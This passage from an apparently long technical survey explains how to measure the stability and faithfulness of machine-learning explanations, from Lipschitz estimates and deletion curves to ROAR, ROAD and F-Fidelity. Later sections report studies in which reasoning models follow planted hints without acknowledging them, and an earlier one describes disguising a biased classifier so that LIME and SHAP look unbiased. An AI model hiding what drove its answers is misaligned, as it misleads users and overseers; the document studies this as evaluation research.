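Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that independent testers lack legal protection and have no established way to report what they find. Many flaws therefore go unreported, so companies cannot fix them, and some researchers report a flaw to only one developer when it affects several. Longpre and Appel propose legal protection for good-faith research, a standard form for reporting flaws, rewards for finding them, and a centre that would forward reports to every affected company. Outsiders could then test a model and alert its developer without first publishing all the details an attacker could use.

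The security objection also covers only part of what companies withhold. Anthropic disclosed nothing on 27 indicators, citing competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google cites trade secrets as one reason for keeping its computing figures private. Yet both companies described how they protect their models from theft, where secrecy might seem easier to justify. Eight of the thirteen companies earned the point for doing so, and Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level of detail weakens security little, if at all. The same is probably true of disclosing most performance drops under ordinary shifts. For example, a hospital would learn a great deal from a diagnosis model's accuracy at a second site, with very little benefit to attackers.

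## Measuring whether explanations stay stable

To measure explanation stability, a tester changes an input slightly, recomputes the explanation and compares the two explanations. Robustness tests follow almost the same steps but compare the model's performance. This makes it easy to mistake a stable explanation for a sign of a robust model. Testers also have many metrics to choose from. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) identified 362 publications with metrics for judging explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups.

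### From a changed input to a score

In the formulas below, E(x) is the explanation for input x, usually a list of feature attributions, x′ is a slightly changed input, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a difference. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the first formal measure, which divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

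local Lipschitz estimate = maximum of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

A low value means that no small change to the input alters the explanation much. No particular value counts as good, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used the estimate only to compare explanation methods. They also had to limit their search for the worst x′, so the true maximum may be higher than the estimate. They allowed 40 attempts per input for SHAP and for LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs around an input.

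In one case, an image classifier identified a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308, and 0.7307 after the worst change the researchers found. The two photographs looked almost identical, but their heat maps were very different.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, left out the division:

max-sensitivity = maximum of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

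Max-sensitivity suits neural networks whose slopes jump at certain inputs. Two inputs on either side of a jump can be extremely close while their explanations stay a fixed distance apart, so the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit, but max-sensitivity stays finite.

Both measures treat any change in the explanation as a fault. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, objected that a model can reach the same prediction for two similar inputs in different ways, and that its explanations should then differ. They trained a small neural network on two classes of points and found that some perturbed points kept their predicted class while their internal representations came to resemble those of the other class. Their measure therefore compares the change in the explanation with a change in the model:

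relative instability = maximum of ‖(E(x) − E(x′)) / E(x)‖ / change in the model, over nearby x′ with the same predicted class

The first division is done feature by feature and gives a percentage change. The tester can then divide by the percentage change in the input, the percentage change in the model's internal representation, or the absolute change in its output scores. The classifier's output for the bull mastiff hardly changed, so dividing by the change in output would make its explanation look extremely unstable. Dividing by the change in representation would give a much lower figure if the network had processed the two photographs differently.

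Agarwal and colleagues tested seven explanation methods, including a random control, on credit, bail and income data, and none was completely stable. Requiring the perturbed input x′ to keep the same predicted class separates instability in the explanation from instability in the model, but it also excludes every case in which a small change alters the predicted class, and those are the first cases to look for when testing robustness.

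A more recent score compares explanations as if they were probability distributions. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, rescale the importance values so that they add up to 1. They then average the Jensen-Shannon divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions, over several noisy copies of the input:

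stability score = 1 − average of D(p, p′)

D(p, p′) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ p′ᵢ log(p′ᵢ/mᵢ), where m is the average of p and p′

They applied the score to models that predict malnutrition in Madagascar from 83 features. SHAP was more stable than LIME for a random forest (0.902 versus 0.700) but slightly less stable for a neural network (0.694 versus 0.738). The ranking of explanation methods may therefore differ between models.

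Tests also differ in the kind of change they apply. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes an experiment on SHAP that shuffled values, replaced them with the median or added random noise.

### Why an explanation can change when the prediction does not

Many explanation methods start from the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output f with respect to each feature. For a small change δ in the input,

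change in output ≈ ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

change in gradient ≈ Hδ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the output curves. If δ points in a direction in which the output is momentarily flat, the first term is zero. The output then changes only in proportion to the square of δ, which is tiny, but the gradient changes in proportion to δ itself, and if the curvature is high it changes a lot.

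In a model that computes x₁ + 0.01 sin(100x₂), the x₂ term is never larger than 0.01 in magnitude. The model's slope with respect to x₂ is cos(100x₂), which is +1 at x₂ = 0 and −1 at x₂ = 0.0314. With x₁ fixed, the output is the same at both points, but the attribution for x₂ reverses sign. The Lipschitz ratio is 2/0.0314, or about 64.

In 2019, researchers showed that people could deliberately exploit this instability. Ghorbani and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that the heat maps changed substantially, and Dombrowski and colleagues traced this vulnerability to the geometry of the model. A dishonest developer can also manipulate the model itself. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstration that developers can disguise a biased classifier so that LIME and SHAP give explanations that look unbiased.

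A common remedy is SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the smoothed explanation changes by at most g/(2σ) per unit of change in the input, where g is the model's steepest slope and σ is the size of the noise, so more noise guarantees more stability. In the ripple example, noise of σ = 0.03 reduces the attribution for x₂ to at most 0.011 everywhere.

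Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad cut the max-sensitivity of gradient explanations for handwritten digits from 0.86 to 0.23 and also made the explanations match the model better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, max-sensitivity stayed at 1.15. They also obtained more stable gradients through adversarial training, but this changes the model as well as the explanation.

Smoothing also changes what the explanation describes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a tension between fidelity to the model at one point and fidelity averaged over that point's neighbourhood. The smoothed explanation of the ripple correctly shows that x₂ hardly matters to the overall trend, but it gives the wrong slope at nearly every point.

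### Perfect scores for explanations that never change

Yeh and colleagues point out that an explanation that is the same for every input has the best possible max-sensitivity, even if it is nonsense. The other measures above share this weakness because they all start from the difference between two explanations.

A constant explanation can also be true. The diagnosis model from the first section computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ from lesion size and the scanner marker, so its gradient is (2, 3) for every patient at every hospital. Its local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative instability are all zero, and its divergence-based score is a perfect 1, yet the model loses 31 points of accuracy at the new hospital. The model that uses lesion size alone also has a constant gradient, (1, 0), so every measure of this kind gives it the same score as the first model, but its accuracy does not drop.

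Widening the range of tests does not solve the problem. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, base a reliability index on four axioms. Explanations should change little when someone adds slight noise to the input. They should treat two features that carry the same information, such as height in inches and in centimetres, as they would treat one. They should change smoothly as the model is updated, and a mild shift in the data should barely move the average explanation. For each type of change, the index is

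reliability = 1 / (1 + average change in the explanation)

Sengupta and colleagues also built a version for sequential data, which compares the explanations for consecutive time steps. To check whether reliable explanations are useful, they measured how well an explanation's highest-ranked features predicted the outcome.

| Explanation | Reliability over time (best = 1) | Predictive usefulness (R²) |
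|---|---|---|
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| Depends only on the label | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Average attribution, used for every input | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Arbitrary constant | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that an explanation must be reliable to be useful, but that reliability alone is not enough. Their results support the first claim less well than the second, because the most useful explanation in the table is also the least reliable.

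Real explanation methods can also score high on stability without explaining anything. The highest stability score in the Madagascar study, 0.978, went to SHAP explanations of an XGBoost model. For some inputs, SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero. Ralinirina and colleagues added a tiny constant to each value so they could calculate the divergence. This turns any two all-zero explanations into identical distributions, which count as perfectly stable.

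*Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) compared the stability of gradient-based methods on five image networks, using max-sensitivity and a version of it that averages over random changes. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, was the most stable single method on three of them. But some of that stability may come from producing heat maps that depend little on the model they are meant to explain. A set of sanity checks from 2018 tested for this dependence, and only plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, according to *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023).

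### Unstable explanations that are correct

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be stable when the model is not. An engineer debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. Someone using the model to learn about a disease or a market needs the influences that persist, and may want explanations more stable than the model.

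The engineer's view is the relevant one for judging robustness, and on that view stability can be misleading. Suppose a second diagnosis model uses lesion size in clear cases and the marker in borderline ones. It computes 2x₁ when |x₁| > 0.5 and 3x₂ otherwise, so its gradient is (2, 0) in clear cases and (0, 3) in borderline ones. If a patient has a marker of +1 and the measured lesion size rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the diagnosis stays the same, but the whole attribution moves from the marker to lesion size. The Lipschitz ratio is 3.6/0.02, or 180, even though both explanations are correct.

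Under the distributions in the first section, this model diagnoses 69.1% of patients correctly from lesion size and uses the marker for another 24.2%, the borderline patients. Its accuracy is therefore 69.1% plus 24.2% times the fraction of borderline patients for whom the marker is right.

| | 2x₁ + 3x₂ | Model that switches |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in the gradient | 0 | 3.6 |
| Accuracy, training hospital | 96.0% | 92.1% |
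| Accuracy, new hospital | 65.1% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy, third hospital | 34.3% | 70.4% |

The model with unstable explanations loses 11 points at the new hospital, while the model with perfectly stable explanations loses 31. Choosing the model with more stable explanations would therefore favor the less robust one.

Instability can still be informative on some data. Vascotto and colleagues tested this on eight tabular data sets. For each case, they made 100 altered copies by moving it part of the way towards typical examples nearby, so that the copies still resembled real data. They discarded copies that changed the prediction. They combined three attribution methods into one feature ranking, then averaged the rank correlations between the original case's ranking and those of its copies. A case with an average of at least 0.80 counted as stable. They also trained three neural networks of different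 sizes on each data set and checked how often the networks disagreed.

| Data set | Networks disagree, stable explanations | Networks disagree, unstable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| HELOC (credit) | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Adult (income) | 6.2% | 19.3% |
| Bank marketing | 4.0% | 9.8% |
| Ocean | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| White wine | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Cancer | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Beans | 4.7% | 4.4% |
| Mushroom | 0% | 0% |

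Unstable explanations clearly mark cases that the networks find ambiguous on the credit and income data, but not on the beans and cancer data. On the mushroom data, nearly 99% of explanations were unstable even though all three networks classified every mushroom correctly. The scores also depend on how the tester combines the methods. When Vascotto and colleagues averaged the attributions instead of combining the rankings, the share of wine cases that passed their full stability check rose from 7.5% to 56.5%. Disagreement between networks is also only a proxy for robustness, since the networks may all rely on the same shortcut.

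### Agreement between methods

A method can be stable and still contradict other methods. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, a philosophical paper, therefore separate the stability of a single method from agreement between methods, and argue that a trustworthy explanation requires both. Let z be an input together with the model's output, and let d(z, z′) be the difference between two such cases. The main conditions are:

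- One method, similar cases: if d(z, z′) is below a set limit, E(z) and E(z′) must be close.
- One method, distinct cases: if d(z, z′) is above a set limit, E(z) and E(z′) must differ.
- Two methods, one case: E₁(z) and E₂(z) must be close, once someone has converted them into a common format.

Schuster and Boge also require different methods to disagree about clearly distinct cases, since methods that always agree may do so for the wrong reasons. They allow exceptions, because the same explanation is sometimes right for two distinct cases.

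The condition on distinct cases rules out giving every case the same explanation. It also helps with adversarial perturbations, because two images that look alike but receive different predictions count as distinct. A method that explains both in the same way therefore fails, however stable it is. Schuster and Boge cite published failures of each kind. Adding a constant to every input changed some heat maps but not the predictions, and two very different predictions received nearly the same heat map. In some of the studies they cite, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

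For the diagnosis model, the gradient (2, 3) gives sick and healthy patients the same explanation, so it fails the condition on distinct cases. This seems harsh, since the model applies one rule to everyone. The contributions 2x₁ and 3x₂ vary between patients and would pass. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up slopes between a baseline and the input, gives these contributions if the baseline is zero, and so does SHAP if it treats the features as independent. The two established methods would then give identical explanations of a model that fails at the next hospital. Those explanations would be right about how the model works, which is all the criteria are meant to establish. Schuster and Boge leave it to future experiments to test how closely meeting the criteria correlates with correct explanations.

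### Explanations on shifted data

All these tests use small changes around known inputs, while a distribution shift can change the data as a whole. Sengupta and colleagues' fourth axiom addresses this by comparing the average explanation in two settings. For the diagnosis model, half the patients are sick, so the positive and negative contributions of lesion size and the marker cancel out. Both averages are zero at all three hospitals, and the reliability score is a perfect 1. Averaging the absolute values would not help, because each feature on its own has the same distribution at every hospital. Only the relationship between the marker and the disease changes, so an alarm based on drift in average explanations would not go off.

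An explanation can also become wrong when the data shift, even if neither it nor the model changes. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives the example of two features that always match in the training data. A model uses only the second, but an explanation describes it as using only the first. The explanation correctly predicts the model's output in every training case, but it may do no better than chance once the features vary independently. Lakkaraju and colleagues propose choosing the explanation that best matches the model under the worst of a set of possible shifts.

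Li and colleagues tested heat-map explanations on camera-trap photographs of animals at four locations, training on three and testing on the fourth. They scored each heat map by revealing a blurred image in the map's order of importance and measuring how quickly the model's confidence recovered. With ordinary training, the average score fell from 0.778 at familiar locations to 0.584 at unfamiliar ones. With invariant risk minimisation, a training method designed for such shifts, the average score fell less, from 0.612 to 0.520, but it was lower in both settings.

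Li and colleagues also show heat maps that highlight tree branches even though the model named the right animal. These individual examples show that correct predictions can come with misleading grounds, but not how often this happens. The average scores cannot show how often either, because Li and colleagues did not limit them to correct predictions, and the model with ordinary training was only 46.1% accurate at unfamiliar locations.

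They then trained models to give consistent explanations across locations. The method blends two pictures of the same kind of animal from different places and penalises the model if its explanation of the blended picture differs from a blend of its explanations of the two originals. A second penalty keeps the explanations sparse. Accuracy at unfamiliar locations rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. This supports the claim that explanations can help people make models more robust, but another experiment, on photographs of everyday objects, shows that consistency alone does not account for the gain.

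| Training | Inconsistency of explanations (ordinary training = 1) | Accuracy on the unfamiliar data set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.000 | 74.6% |
| Consistency penalty only | 0.909 | 78.1% |
| Sparsity penalty only | 0.364 | 71.2% |
| Both penalties | 0.773 | 80.2% |

The model with by far the most consistent explanations was the least accurate. The sparsity penalty pushes attributions towards zero, and two explanations close to zero cannot differ much.

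## Measuring whether explanations match the model

When a heat map highlights a strange part of a picture, either the model relies on that part or the explanation is wrong about the model. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at the map cannot reliably tell which. Researchers use faithfulness tests to find out. In most of these tests, they change the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and record the effect on the model's output.

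### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, described a widely used version for image classifiers. The tester ranks the pixels by importance and replaces them with a filler, such as plain grey, starting with the most important. If the model really relies on those pixels, the probability it gives to its original answer falls quickly. The insertion test runs the other way, adding pixels to an empty or blurred picture. With s for the model's score for its original answer,

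deletion score = area under the curve of s as the top-ranked features disappear (lower is better)

insertion score = area under the curve of s as the top-ranked features return (higher is better)

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, a paper from 2026, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single faithfulness score.

Petsiuk and colleagues wanted to test explanations without human judgement. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it. If testers compared its heat map with an outline of the car, they would mark down a correct explanation for including the road.

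A diseased patient with a lesion size (x₁) of 0.5 and a scanner marker (x₂) of +1 gets a score of 4 from the diagnosis model, 2x₁ + 3x₂. Using zero as the filler gives these results:

| Order of features | Score as features disappear | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker first | 4, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Lesion size first | 4, 3, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Both areas correctly favour the ranking that puts the marker first.

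### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

The curves depend only on the order of the features. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a test of the numbers themselves. The tester picks random sets of features, resets each set to a baseline value, and compares the drop in output with the sum of the attributions for that set:

faithfulness correlation = correlation, over sets S, between the sum of attributions in S and f(x) − f(x with S reset)

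The best possible correlation is 1. Pictures have too many possible sets of features to try them all. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random sets, each containing about 5% of the features. Because the sets are all the same size, adding a constant to every attribution does not change the correlation. An explanation could therefore score 1 while giving credit to features that the model ignores.

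The infidelity measure of Yeh and colleagues does depend on the size of the numbers. If I is a random change to the input and E(x) is the explanation,

infidelity = average of (I·E(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])², over many changes I

The product I·E(x) is the change in output that the explanation predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so zero is best. Because the formula multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature, E(x) for the diagnosis model must contain the weights 2 and 3, not the contributions 2x₁ and 3x₂.

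For the same patient, we can compare the true contributions (1 for lesion size, 3 for the marker) with an explanation that credits lesion size with all 4 points.

| What the tester deletes | Actual drop | Drop predicted by true contributions | Drop predicted by lesion-only explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion size | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Marker | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Over these three deletions, the true contributions have a correlation of 1 and an infidelity of 0. The lesion-only explanation has a correlation of −0.19 and an infidelity of 6.

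Some testers check only whether the attributions add up to the total change in output, a property called completeness. This simpler check is too weak, as the bottom row shows, because the false explanation passes it too. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that any method designed to satisfy completeness passes this check trivially.

Infidelity also depends on which changes the tester chooses, so that choice partly determines which method scores best. Yeh and colleagues proved that several established methods are each the best possible explanation for some choice of changes. For example, plain gradients are best for tiny changes to one feature at a time, and SHAP-style attributions for a particular pattern of random deletions. Developers can also optimise for the measure directly. Decker and colleagues combined attribution methods using weights that minimised infidelity, and a low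 infidelity score for such a combination is weak evidence that it is faithful in any other sense. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that infidelity and two deletion scores used on text do not always agree.

### Perfect faithfulness and a 31-point loss

The contributions 2x₁ and 3x₂ exactly predict the effect of every deletion for every patient at every hospital. The diagnosis model's explanations therefore get perfect scores on these tests, even though the model lost 31 points at the new hospital.

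The same problem arises with more complicated models, because the formulas above use the input, the explanation and the model's outputs, but not the correct answer. If the marker stopped predicting the disease, a given patient's faithfulness score would stay the same. A hospital therefore could not use these scores to choose between this model and the one that uses lesion size alone.

Faithfulness matters because it lets readers draw conclusions about the model from its explanation. A doctor who sees that three of the four points came from the marker, and knows the attributions are faithful, has good reason to distrust the model. If the doctor didn't know they were faithful, he or she might reasonably blame the explanation method instead.

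### Inputs unlike the training data

The diagnosis example makes deletion look easier than it is. Testers often replace a deleted value with the average, which is 0 for the marker at the training hospital, but no patient has a marker of 0. The model gives a sensible output for this value only because it is linear.

Suppose another model computes 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 10(1 − x₂²). The extra term is zero whenever the marker is +1 or −1, so this model gives every real patient the same score as the original. But when a tester deletes our patient's marker, the score rises from 4 to 11. The contribution of 3 looks badly wrong, and an explanation that gave the marker −7 would pass the test.

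The central technical problem with deletion tests is that a model learns little or nothing in training about inputs with pieces missing. If deleting part of an input changes the output, the tester cannot tell whether the model relied on the missing information or is behaving oddly because the input is unfamiliar.

The filler can introduce false evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon to a classifier. They used a blurred background for insertion, but kept a constant colour for deletion because a classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contained. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) cites an experiment in which the ranking of six attribution methods changed with the filler. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) found that black images with no content can produce high confidence. It adds that a partly deleted picture may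 produce the right output by a different internal route from the original, which neither curve would reveal.

When pixels in a picture are replaced, a network's accuracy can fall mostly because the picture looks unfamiliar, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.68% of clean photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels. New networks that they trained on photographs with the same kind of damage reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for the task was still there.

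Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of this account. They argue that for a single trained model the cause of the change is clear, because the prediction changed when the tester replaced some features. On this view, −7 is a true statement about the altered diagnosis model. They object instead that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model has learned from data, whereas its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends heavily on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. In their example, a model judges the sentiment of single words. If the tester hides the only word, the model always receives the same placeholder, which it never encountered in training. Every importance score then depends on an output that the model did not learn from data.

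A model's odd behaviour on odd inputs can also matter in its own right. If a scanner at the new hospital began to send blank markers, coded as 0, the 10-point jump would affect real diagnoses. A deletion is a small diversity shift, so a deletion test partly measures robustness to missing data. That is useful to know, although the tester set out to measure whether the explanation matches the model. The test also doesn't show how the model handles a marker that is present and misleading.

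### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues responded with ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The tester computes explanations for all the training and test pictures, replaces the pixels marked as most important with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the damaged pictures. Lower accuracy in the new network indicates a better explanation method. By this test, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, were much better.

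ROAR ranks the diagnosis model's features correctly. At the training hospital, a model retrained without the marker would be 84.1% accurate, while one retrained without lesion size could follow the marker and be 95% accurate. Removing the marker therefore lowers accuracy by about 12 points, and removing lesion size lowers it by only 1.

The method takes a lot of computation, since Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each explanation method at each level of removal. They also scored these retrained networks rather than the network that the explanations described, which matters when features are redundant. Suppose the hospital's records include a scanner serial number that always matches the marker, and the original model does not use the serial number. A model retrained without the marker could use the serial number instead and remain 96.0% accurate, so the marker would seem unimportant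 even though the original model relies on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing many levels of removal, because accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant copy is gone.

### Better filling

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) traces another problem with retraining to the shape of the holes left by removing pixels. Suppose a network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester removes it and leaves a hole in the same place. The retrained network can infer the answer from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues also trained a network on the outlines of areas removed from small colour photographs, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy,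 compared with 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

An alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the removed pixels harder to detect. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. This made the results much more consistent. The rankings from removing the most important pixels first had no correlation with those from removing the least important first when a fixed filler was used, but the correlation rose to about 0.6 with ROAD.

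Rankings with and without retraining also became very similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the time needed to test one explanation method from 3,903 seconds to 33. The two removal orders still gave somewhat different results, but the researchers suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be better at identifying irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

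A less obvious problem with realistic filling is that it can change what the test measures. In the diagnosis example, a tester could fill in a missing marker with a value predicted from lesion size. At the training hospital, patients with a lesion size of 0.5 have an average marker of about 0.42. Deleting our patient's marker would then lower the score by 1.75 on average, not 3. The smaller figure measures what the marker adds to what lesion size already suggests. It therefore understates how much the model relies on the marker, which an assessor looking for shortcuts needs to know.

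ROAR and ROAD also share a bias towards blurry heat maps. Blurring a finished map cannot add information about the model, because blurring uses only the map. Yet Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some improvements were small. Blurry maps probably score better because they produce solid holes, which destroy more of the picture than scattered ones. When Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph, a retrained network was 71.0% accurate if the removed pixels were scattered at random, but 28.2% accurate if they formed one random rectangle.

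### Fine-tuning on damaged inputs

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt the model to the holes instead of disguising them. They fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing. Since the holes are random, they reveal nothing about the explanations under test, and one copy serves for every explanation method. The tester then removes a random selection of the features marked as important, never exceeding the share of the input that could be missing during fine-tuning:

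F-Fidelity = accuracy on intact inputs − accuracy after removing a random part of the important features

A large drop counts in the explanation's favour. A companion score removes unimportant features, and there a small drop is best.

To test the measure itself, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from established methods and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. A sound measure should rank the versions from least to most noisy. The table gives the rank correlation with that order for a set of small photographs, with signs adjusted so that 1 means a perfect match and −1 means the order is fully reversed.

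| Explanation method | Plain deletion | ROAR | Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |

For Grad-CAM, plain deletion and ROAR gave better scores to noisier explanations. Only F-Fidelity got the order roughly right. On the companion test with unimportant features, all four measures were perfect. Plain deletion also did well on a set of film reviews, so it does not always need the repair.

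The experiment assumes that the explanations were good before the noise was added and cannot show whether they were. F-Fidelity scores also describe the fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. If someone fine-tuned the altered diagnosis model on patients with missing markers, it would probably stop adding 10 points when the marker was 0. That would remove a distortion from the test, but the scores would then describe a model that behaves differently from the original.

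Hase and colleagues avoid this mismatch by including damaged inputs when they train the model that people will use. They add a copy of each training text with at least half of its words removed. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six text data sets, which seems a small loss. However, only the developer can train the model this way, so an outside assessor who receives a finished model must use the other repairs.

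### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Testers can also check an explanation by deleting words from a language model's prompt. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that such tests can be unfair when they remove more information for one attribution method than for another, and proposes a correction.

But language models also explain themselves in words. Many write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This text does not give each input a number that a tester could check against a deletion. Researchers therefore plant an influence and see whether the text mentions it:

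1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor favours C.
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all switched answers

Work in 2023 showed that biased prompts could change a model's answers without the model mentioning the bias in its reasoning. That year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran something closer to a deletion test, cutting the written reasoning short or inserting mistakes and then checking whether the final answer changed. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and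 DeepSeek R1 39%.

*Lie to Me* (2026) tested several families of newer reasoning models and found large differences in how often they acknowledged hints. In every family, models were less likely to acknowledge hints that applied social pressure than hints that involved breaking rules. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet judged the responses and 82.6% when a combination of keyword patterns and another language model was used. For hints that invited the model to agree with somebody, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. Rates from studies with different judges are therefore hard to compare, and the higher figures in 2026 do not by themselves show that models have become more likely to acknowledge hints.

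The result also depends on which text counts as the explanation. Three models in *Lie to Me* nearly always acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but almost never in the answer that followed.

| Model | Hint acknowledged in reasoning | Hint acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

An auditor with access to the reasoning would learn about the hint. A user who saw only the answer would not.

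Chance can distort the rate too. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of four-option questions when asked again without a hint, and the changes are spread evenly over the other three options. About 3% of questions will then count as switches to the hinted option even if the hint has no effect. If the observed switching rate is 12%, a quarter of the switches may be accidental, and a model that reported every real influence would score about 75%.

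A chain of thought can also mention a hint and still be unfaithful. A model can write that it noticed the hint and ignored it when the hint actually decided the answer, and a keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a language model as the judge partly because keyword searches can mislead. The paper mainly argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might prompt a model to consider an argument that then leads it to the answer. Reasoning that gives the argument but omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false.

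A planted hint works like a shortcut, so the test has some bearing on robustness. A high acknowledgement rate suggests that someone reading the reasoning would learn about this kind of shortcut. But the rate counts only cases in which the model followed the hint, and in those cases the model would be wrong whenever the hint was wrong. The test also covers only influences that the tester thought to plant, so it would not have covered the scanner marker, which nobody planted.

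### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another test asks whether an explanation helps a reader predict what the model will do next. The model answers a question and explains its answer. The tester then writes altered versions of the question. A reader, who may be a person or another language model, uses the explanation to predict the model's answers to them:

precision = predictions that match the model's answers / all predictions made

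In 2023, Yanda Chen and colleagues gave the example of a model that says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect the same model to say that penguins can fly. If it says they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct. They measured precision, the share of such predictions that match the model's answers, and found that it was low for language models' explanations and did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. They also measured how widely an explanation applies, because one that merely restates the question does not help a reader predict other answers.

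An explanation's measured precision depends heavily on which altered questions the tester chooses. Suppose the diagnosis model is given the false explanation that it uses lesion size alone. A reader would then predict disease whenever lesion size was above 0. For ordinary patients at the training hospital, these predictions would match the model about 83% of the time, because lesion size and the marker usually agree. A tester who used only these familiar cases would probably accept the false explanation. If the tester instead assigned each patient's marker at random, precision would fall to about 66%.

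The true explanation, "twice the lesion size plus three times the marker", has a precision of 100% in both tests because a reader could use it to predict every diagnosis the model makes, including the wrong ones.

### How stable written explanations are

Written explanations can also change when the input contains noise. In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this for shopping recommendations. They gave four language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, an artificial customer's purchase history and a recommended item, and asked them to explain the recommendation. They then altered the history and asked again about the same item. The alterations included random extra purchases, a shuffled order, purchases from unusual categories and missing details, each at five levels of severity. This gave 500 pairs of explanations per model.

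The stability score is a weighted average of four similarities between the two texts: shared words, shared keywords, shared phrases and length. A score of 1 means the texts match on all four.

| Model | Average stability |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.532 |
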